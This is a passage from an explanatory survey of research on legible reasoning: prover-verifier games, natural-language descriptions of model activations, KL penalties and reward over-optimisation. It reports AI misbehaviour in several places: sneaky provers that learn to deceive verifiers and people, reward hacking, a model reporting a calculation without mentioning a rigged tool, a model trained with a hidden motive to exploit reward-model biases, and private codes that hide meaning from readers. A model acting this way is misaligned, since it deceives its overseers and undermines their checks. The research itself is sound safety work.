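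Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for legibility the *legibility tax*. OpenAI puts it at half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with legibility training and 80% with correctness-only training, which would put the starting model at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues warn that their result may overstate the tax, because the prover had to use the same text as both its working and its proof. They also didn't compare their result with an earlier, more legible stage of the correctness-only training.

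Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget gave similar results, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. One solution to a problem about ages kept repeating the phrase "define some useful concepts" and ended with a sum of money. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the provers' solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They hadn't tuned the settings for each size, which may explain some of the failures.

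Retraining the verifier may not be enough alone. In another experiment, the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. In each round, the prover trained until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, and the verifier then trained on the results. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, so the verifier had become harder to exploit, but people's ability to judge the solutions didn't change significantly.

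That human result comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired. In the same pilot, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions in later rounds. If that second result holds, the method makes a model better at deceiving people as well as at explaining.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers and then keep it fixed, while a translator rewrites its solutions for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's final answer, while a sneaky version of it writes solutions that support wrong answers. On a test of 1,024 school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the original method.

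That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The models were small, and Kim and Lee note that in their version of the original method, the model had to write its proof without first working out the problem, which may have caused much of the method's low score. The translations became shorter and more structured, but without human ratings, Kim and Lee can't show that they were as legible as Kirchner and colleagues' solutions. The translator is faithful only to the solver's answer, so it may give an argument that the solver never used.

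When the solver is wrong, a good translation should make the error easy to see. The reward for translating a wrong answer falls as the translation's score rises further above the average of its group of four. But any translation below the average gets −2, and the highest of four normalised scores can't exceed about 1.7, so every above-average translation of a wrong answer earns more than every below-average one. The method relies on the verifier to reject translations of wrong answers.

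*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) argues that the type of game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person reviewing a fixed model's answer, and sets separate limits on two mistakes the person can make, rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one. A single accuracy figure, like those for human judges in the 45-second tests, combines the two mistakes.

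*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a test that needs no human judges. The test gives weaker models progressively longer openings of a solution and measures how their accuracy changes. Steady improvement would suggest that the steps help, while a sudden jump might mean that the text had just revealed the answer.

### Tying the penalty to the reader or retraining the reader

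A reader penalty lowers the reward for text that the student model finds improbable given what came before. This discourages copied answers and unexplained leaps, as well as private code words if the student is frozen. The method needs only questions with known solutions. But text the student finds probable may be false. A student that is bad at division might give the wrong quotient, 3.25, almost the same probability as the correct one, 2.875, and the penalty would then hardly discourage the error. The penalty would also lower the reward for a true but surprising step, even when the solution depends on it.

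Retraining the verifier directly targets its mistakes. The unsupported summaries that Roit and colleagues' frozen entailment model accepted would have been useful training examples if they had been correctly labeled and the model had been retrained. Retraining protects only against tricks that some prover has already found, and each example needs a correct label. Kirchner and colleagues' labels covered only the final answer, so a faulty argument that reached the right number still counted as correct.

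Those labels also distinguish their verifier from the reader in the translation game, which learned private meanings from the generator's own messages. The prover cannot influence which answers are correct. Cetin and colleagues suggest next training their teacher and student together. If the student learned to recover solutions from whatever the teacher wrote, it could learn to predict the teacher's shorthand, and the reader penalty would no longer discourage that shorthand.

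## Descriptions of a model's activations rewarded by reconstruction

Cetin and colleagues could check their teacher's explanations by giving students new problems with known answers. There is no such answer key for what goes on inside a language model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a generator to describe a model's internal state in English. They rewarded it according to how accurately a second model could rebuild that state from the description alone.

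### From numbers to English and back

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and passes it to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, each activation has 3,584 numbers. An activation can encode the topic of the text, the kind of word that should come next, or an answer the model has already worked out, but people can't read any of this from the numbers.

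The generator, called the *verbaliser*, starts as a copy of the target model, whose activations it has to describe. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains the activation where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens in Anthropic's version. The reader, called the *reconstructor*, is a copy of the target model's earlier layers. It receives only the text and outputs an activation. The target model stays frozen.

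If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces, the basic reward is

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two activations with a minus sign, after scaling h to a length of 1. To report how well a trained pair does, the researchers use the *fraction of variance explained*:

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

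Here h̄ is the average of the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.6 from h̄ and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.18, the score is 0.7.

Each training step updates both models. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more probable. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by supervised training, with the original activation as the target. It therefore keeps adapting to how the verbaliser writes, and this kind of adaptation let private meanings develop in the translation and image games.

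Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires a description "to be human-readable, or even to bear any semantic relation" to the activation. A meaningless string would receive the full reward if the reconstructor had learned which activation it stood for. They rely on a supervised baseline and a KL penalty to prevent this.

### A warm start from guesses

A supervised baseline needs example descriptions to learn from, but nobody can write a correct description of an activation, so the researchers used guesses. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. Claude received the text but not the activation, so its answers mostly describe the passage. For example, one passage about a purge of Korean officials in 1519 broke off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude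 noted the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty.

The verbaliser then learned to write Claude's summary from the activation at the point where the passage broke off, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this *warm start*, and before any reinforcement learning, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases. One visible effect is that the verbaliser kept the format of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, throughout its later training.

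The KL penalty uses the warm-started verbaliser as its reference. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up. This shows that the warm start was necessary, but not how much the penalty adds. A later study, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), also leaves that question open, because it trained several kinds of verbaliser, all with a penalty weight of 0.01.

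### Better reconstruction, false details

By the end of training, Anthropic's pairs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests in which they could predict some of what the activation should contain, and scores on them rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 verbaliser's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

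Writing quality declined steadily over the same period. This may be partly because the researchers based the reward on the logarithm of the error. Halving the error increases the reward by the same amount whether the error is large or already small, so the verbaliser has a strong incentive to keep making small improvements. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the writing was substantially better at the same level of reconstruction.

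The verbaliser also made many false statements about the text that the target model was processing, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Researchers who later repeated the method reported that, for Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of claims about other details. In one description, the verbaliser wrongly named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" as a source mentioned in a passage about Korean historical records.

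A made-up example shows how the reward can encourage guessing. Suppose a passage is about a Joseon king, and the activation encodes the dynasty clearly but the king's name only faintly. The description "Joseon court history" might leave a reconstruction error of 0.24. Adding the right king might reduce it to 0.19, and adding the wrong one to 0.20, because any Joseon king's name helps the reconstructor produce an activation typical of text about Joseon kings. A verbaliser that can't identify the king therefore earns more reward by guessing a name than by leaving it out. An entailment reward encourages it to leave the name out, since that is the safest choice.

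Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions to see how the reconstruction changed. On average, deleting a true claim did the most damage, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. This suggests that related false claims also helped the reconstruction. The results for individual claims were too noisy to tell which ones were true.

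### Looking for meaning hidden in the wording

If the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a code, rewording a description would destroy the information in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden meaning, though they think enough further training would probably produce it.

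Condensing each description to two or three sentences did much more damage, as did rewriting it to be coherent, which meant removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers attribute the damage to lost information. That seems right, but the damage also suggests that the reconstructor was using contradictory claims. A verbaliser might convey "a poem that will end in *rabbit*" by producing several different made-up last lines. The reconstructor can extract what they have in common, but a person who takes any one of them literally will be misled.

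Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the paraphrase test on a verbaliser that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, using a model from outside the pair to do the rewriting. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstructed activation 2.1% as far as replacing the description with that of a different conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the pair may have some conventions about word order. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones.

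Private codes did appear in a simpler setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small verbalisers on stories and marketplace listings built from templates, so that every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. Dingeto then replaced it with a second reconstructor that had never been trained on the verbaliser's output. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't just due to the second reconstructor being worse overall.

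### Starting from false statements

The paraphrase results suggest that the released verbalisers use words in roughly their ordinary senses. They don't explain why the verbalisers make true statements, which the reward doesn't require. Researchers outside Anthropic investigated this by training two verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and varying what Claude wrote for the warm start. Claude made its usual guesses for one verbaliser, but had to make every statement false for the other. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for instance, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

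A statement counts as *plausible* if it is true of the passage, because nobody can check it against the activation itself. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the verbalisers' statements about 1,000 new passages.

| Warm start | Variance explained, before → after reinforcement learning | Plausible statements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

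After reinforcement learning, the verbaliser that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the other verbaliser, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The training also made the other verbaliser's statements less plausible, a decline that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not found with the Claude models.

The reward did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add this sentence to every description, then stopped within the first 100 of 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 rounds. These descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage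 took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another.

False statements can distinguish activations if they vary with the passage. Even when Claude had to make everything false, it almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and much of the reconstruction seems to depend on that part of the description. A verbaliser that learned only from the last paragraph of each guess, which covers the end of the passage, still explained 0.67 of the variance. The false statements were also often on the right theme. For a passage about exercising with manual resistance, the verbaliser trained on falsehoods described a book about designing exercise programmes for rehabilitation.

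As with the true and false railway announcements, if both kinds of description earn the same reward, the reward doesn't push the verbaliser to switch from the kind it already writes, and the KL penalty discourages switching. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for that model. Both verbalisers were also far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

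### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation represents or does. Similarly, "the man drinking gin" can help you find the right person at a party even if his glass contains water.

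They prefer a test that doesn't depend on the explanation being tested. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misinterpreted the feature, the answer probably wouldn't have changed that way. A reconstructor can't provide such a test, because it learned what the descriptions mean from the verbaliser.

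Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closest to the real one won. The verbaliser's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing.

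In one case, the changed description said a user was asking about copyright instead of trademark. On average, changing one claim like this increased the angle between the reconstructed and real activations by 0.06 degrees. Rewording the description lightly, without changing any claims, increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reward would therefore be higher for a false description in the verbaliser's usual words than for a true one in slightly different words.

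The 60.2% may be too pessimistic, because the test assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true. Many of its details are false, so some comparisons are probably between two false claims, and we shouldn't expect the original to win those. The angles don't depend on that assumption.

Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from a released verbaliser for the same model by replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, since the method detected only 28% of cases in a check where the activation was known to encode the topic. Many of the details were probably missing from the activation, because a simple classifier trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic. The verbaliser could not report the missing details correctly, and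 it would have gained little reward by leaving them out.

Changing many details at once does lower the score. In an informal experiment on Anthropic's released verbalisers, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the variance explained by 0.39, while keeping those details but rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.10. This seems to conflict with Dingeto's conclusion that the score mostly reflects the general topic, but some of the replacements in the experiment also changed the topic, such as "Stripe Payment" for "Bing Maps". Names may convey a theme efficiently even when they are wrong.

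### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the activation

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common objection to these methods, which is that a verbaliser can do well by guessing the text near the activation. Some of the best evidence against this comes from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, in which Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used activations that no text had produced. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", then did the same for thousands of other analogies. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the word that completed the analogy, such as "queen". The descriptions almost never included the subtracted word.

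The paper on informative tokens tested 12 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalisers trained on the original models, with no further training, stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. These two studies looked for one particular word, so they show that information from the activation reaches the description, but they don't show that the rest of the description is correct.

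Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions could reveal information that a model couldn't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or descriptions of its activations from reading that text, and asked it about the writer's age, the writer's native language or the period in which the text was written. It answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone than Qwen did from the descriptions, so this advantage may shrink as models improve.

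### Using the descriptions in audits

Anthropic's researchers use the descriptions mainly to find hypotheses that they can check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, and often before anything in the message suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

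In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing its computation supported this.

A wrong detail does limited harm in this kind of work. For the Russian replies, the descriptions only had to be right about the language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since those are more often true.

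They also tested whether the descriptions could show that a model had recognised a safety test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that referred to a test. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Making the prompts more realistic reduced these references. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they point out that a state representing artificial wording would show the same pattern as a belief about being tested.

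Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the models that scored its answers. An AI auditor then tried to work out why the model behaved oddly, without access to the training data. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

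It is also weaker evidence about the activations than it looks. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained information about the biases. Some descriptions may have drawn on that information instead of on the activation. An auditor might not mind, because the clue is useful either way, but a correct description of the model isn't necessarily a correct description of the activation.

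### Better scores, less useful descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing tracked several auditing skills over 500 rounds of training on Qwen3-8B. All of them improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. But they got worse at revealing when a text was written and what method the model had used to solve a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions gradually drop information that matters to an auditor but contributes little to reconstruction, in favor of information that contributes more.

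A verbaliser can improve reconstruction by copying the passage, which tells an auditor nothing new. A verbaliser given the activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. It explained about 0.8 of the variance. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no description, reached 0.64. Much of a high score can therefore come from quotations, which are accurate but available to anyone with the original text. The copying didn't noticeably hurt the final auditing scores.

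### Rewarding true claims

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a factuality reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text before the activation and with four continuations written by the target model, then gave it an accuracy score s from 1 to 9. The new reward was

−‖h − AR(z)‖² + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

The researchers chose the weight so that the score would account for about half of the variation in the reward. They used this reward only for 50 extra rounds after the usual 500, and raised the weight gradually over the first 25. The descriptions' claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that the descriptions named artificially added concepts less often.

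Earlier experiments penalised false claims throughout training. This also reduced them, but apparently by making the descriptions vague and hedged. One passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbaliser wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The one with factuality training throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" in a university setting, which is true but gives an auditor much less to work with. The entailment reward had a similar effect on the BBC summaries.

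Some of the benefit of the brief version probably comes from stopping early. The verbaliser had already learned to write specific descriptions, and 50 rounds gave it little time to replace them with vague ones. The judge was also told to give almost no credit for vague statements. But a vagueness score still rose from 3.2 to 3.6 over those 50 rounds, so a longer run might well have had the same result as the earlier experiments.

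The factuality reward also covers only statements about the text, which the judge can check, and no schedule can fix that. The judge was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it had no way to verify them, but those are the claims auditors most want to rely on. A verbaliser could become accurate about the text and remain just as unreliable about what the model is planning.

A less demanding version of the same idea rewards the verbaliser for including names and numbers that appear in the source text. In an informal experiment on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of names and numbers found in the source from 12% to 42%, with no loss of reconstruction. Again, the verbaliser can earn this reward by copying. Denamganaï suggests training with pairs of true and false descriptions, so that the reward depends on telling them apart, but hasn't tested this.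 The method would still require someone to know which description in each pair is true.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences, but a separate check of the individual claims showed no improvement. Dingeto therefore changed the target model, using a method called RECAP. It adds small classifiers during the target model's training and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts easy to extract from its activations. In the template stories and listings, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

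The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were which words from a set appeared in the passage, and new verbalisers got them right only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with nearly 0% without RECAP. But RECAP made it easier for a newly trained classifier to check the verbaliser's claims directly against the activation. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, the classifier scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When an adversary edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the figure was still 95% with RECAP but fell to 51%, about chance, without it.

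## How far a penalty can keep meaning in place

Anthropic trained its verbalisers with a KL penalty, and they kept writing readable English, but many of their statements were false. The penalty could do little to prevent this because it depends only on how improbable a text is under the supervised baseline, and a false sentence can be quite probable.

### The cost of a wrong name

Suppose a summariser has to say who will chair an inquiry. The article names Ruth Hale as chair and Martin Cole as her deputy. The baseline names Hale as chair 60% of the time, names Cole 30% of the time, and writes something else 10% of the time. A generator that always writes the same text has a KL divergence from the baseline of −log ρ, where ρ is the baseline's probability for that text.

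| The generator always writes | Baseline probability | KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale (true) | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Cole (false) | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| One particular string of gibberish | one in a billion | 20.7 | 2.07 |

The penalty for the false name is only about 0.07 higher than for the true one. If the reader's mistakes give Cole a reward advantage larger than that, the false summary has the higher total. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, no gain in reward could offset the penalty for always writing the gibberish. So the penalty strongly deters nonsense but does very little to prevent a plausible falsehood.

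At the optimum derived earlier, the generator mixes the two names in the ratio

P(Cole) / P(Hale) = (0.3 / 0.6) × exp(reward advantage of Cole / β)

With β = 0.1, Cole becomes as likely as Hale when its reward is 0.07 higher, and ten times as likely when its reward is 0.3 higher. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the same formula for any two outputs. It notes that if both have the same probability under the reference model, only the reward determines which becomes more likely.

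If β were raised to 1, Cole would need an advantage of 0.69. But a larger β also makes it harder to correct the baseline. If the reader correctly gives Hale an advantage of 0.3, the generator is 40 times as likely to produce Hale as Cole at β = 0.1, but only 2.7 times as likely at β = 1. A better baseline helps without this drawback. If the baseline were already 200 times as likely to produce Hale, Cole would need an advantage of 0.53 even at β = 0.1. However, the BBC summariser's baseline was weak on names and job titles, and the entailment model accepted invented ones.

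### Curves of measured and true reward

The name example concerns a single fact, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overall quality changes as a generator moves away from its baseline. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model while tracking both scores. The smaller model's score is the measured reward, and the gold model's score is the true one.

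As the KL divergence grew, the measured reward kept rising, but the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. This is the standard picture of over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the true reward:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

reranking: R(d) = d (a − b d)

The baseline's reward is set to zero, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. A larger b means an earlier and lower peak. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2b) for reranking. According to the formulas, the gain is gone once the KL reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak for reinforcement learning, or four times for reranking. If quality peaked at 10 nats, the system would be no better than its baseline at 74 nats with reinforcement learning or 40 nats with reranking, and worse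 beyond that.

Gao and colleagues chose their reranking formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates per prompt (about 6 nats of KL), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates (about 10 nats). They also found that larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. A larger generator gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

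Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers varied the penalty, a stronger one made the generator settle closer to the baseline, which had the same effect as stopping the training early. At any given distance from the baseline, a penalised generator had a higher measured reward but no detectable gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can limit how far the generator moves but can't increase the true reward at a given distance.

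Gao and colleagues also considered why the true reward falls at all. If the measured reward were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising, only more slowly. With equal variances, half of every gain in measured reward would be a gain in true reward. Some other kind of error must therefore cause the decline, and they mainly blame reward models that fail on text unlike their training data. A KL penalty suits that problem because it keeps the text familiar, but it is much less suited to a reader that prefers "Cole", since that summary is already familiar.

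The gold reward model also only stands in for people. The experiments don't account for any difference between its scores and what people want, so they can't show how much over-optimisation people would notice.

### What later work adds to the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in direct preference optimization and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but didn't stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

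Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. The reasoning starts from a simple choice. The best of n independent draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of exp(K) texts, but M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, and only some of those are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, the data can't identify anything better, and further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

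If 1,000 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, the useful budget is about 7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats. These figures are illustrative, because the theory assumes that the quality of one text can't be used to predict the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalise between similar texts.

The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that the best true reward grows very slowly with M, but it barely distinguishes the two logarithmic formulas. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, and they leave training a generator and human preferences to future work. If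 something similar holds for readers, a reader that learned from few examples, like the version of BERT limited to beginners' words, could support only a small KL budget.

A penalty's effect may depend on more than distance, however. In theory, resetting the penalty's reference model during training should only weaken the penalty, as in the restaurant example. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared training with and without resets. The measured rewards ended in roughly the same range, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum ignores. This suggests that neither the formula nor the curves of Gao and colleagues fully describe what a penalty does.

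### When a few texts have enormous errors

On these curves, a small KL is fairly safe, because the true reward rises before it falls. But in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They proved that even a tiny KL can fail to protect quality if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve.

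Suppose the chance that a baseline text has an error larger than t is 1/t². The trained generator writes such texts slightly more often, just enough to add 10 to the average reward, and otherwise behaves exactly like the baseline.

| Size of the error | Baseline frequency | Trained frequency | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.08 |
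| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 |

In the second row, 99,999 texts in 100,000 come from the same distribution as before, so the average quality has hardly changed. Yet measured reward rises as much as in the first row, with about a five-hundredth of the KL. A generator that chooses ever rarer texts can reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, and no value of β prevents this. With a light tail, where for example the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), the same strategy requires a KL of about 10 nats however extreme the texts are.

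The theorem assumes that the reward is heavy-tailed under the baseline and that the score depends only on the finished text. For quality to stay near the baseline's, true quality must also have a light tail, but errors and quality need not be independent. A more encouraging theorem for light tails shows that lowering β raises true quality without limit if errors and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues think real rewards violate that independence assumption.

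Kwa and colleagues also say that the disastrous generators are only one family of high-reward generators, so training might instead find others in which both the KL and the quality rise. They argue informally, though, that an adaptive penalty that holds the KL at a target would probably leave quality near the baseline's, because extreme errors in the reward raise it more for the same KL than better answers do.

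The reward models they tested did not seem to have heavy tails. They sampled 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They then searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 50 times the gain. This is fairly good evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model's rewards don't have heavy tails, but a stronger search might find worse cases.

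*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) did produce heavier tails by attacking a reward model with unusual token sequences. As the generator moved away from its baseline, the gold reward rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but usually rose and then levelled off under a Rényi penalty. Rényi divergence depends on a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so it increases much more than KL divergence when texts become thousands of times more probable. In both rows of the table above, a Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 4.6 nats.

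A Rényi penalty doesn't help with the wrong name. A generator that always writes "Cole" has a Rényi divergence of 1.20 nats, the same as its KL divergence, because the only probability ratio involved is 1/0.3.

### Rewards with a ceiling

Most understanding-based rewards avoid the heavy-tail problem because they have a maximum. F1 can't exceed 1, so a text that the generator writes 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. The logarithm of a success rate can't exceed 0. Any reward on texts of limited length has some maximum, so the problem depends on whether rare errors are large enough to dominate the average. The limit also has to apply to each text. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting only the average reward doesn't solve the problem, because the KL and any real improvement are then close to zero under the optimal policy.

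A ceiling does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, as the name example shows. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies rewards of 0 or 1, given by a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of answers at first and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all answers are correct. If the acceptance rate, which is also the average reward, then rises to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises to 40%, only 48% of all answers are correct.

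Moya and colleagues give two reasons the wrong share grows. First, an update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, because they share some feature. Second, accepted errors contribute more to each update as they become more common.

The paper also proves that no remedy based only on what is recorded during such training is guaranteed to work. If the reader accepts both "Hale" and "Cole", the recorded texts, rewards and probabilities would be the same whichever of them was really the chair. Any penalty computed from those records would therefore change the generator in the same way, so it isn't guaranteed to reduce use of the false name without also reducing use of the true one. The paper gives regularisation, the general term for restraints such as the KL penalty, as an example.

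This result concerns guarantees, so it allows for every possible assignment of truth to accepted answers, including ones in which the baseline is usually wrong. If the baseline learned from accurate human text, some of those assignments are far less likely, and a penalty for moving away from it can still help in practice. For a guarantee, Moya and colleagues need someone to check some of the accepted answers. They use these *audits* to correct each update. In experiments that included a language model, the correction reduced accepted errors and raised the share of correct answers.

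### Reasoning scored only through the answer

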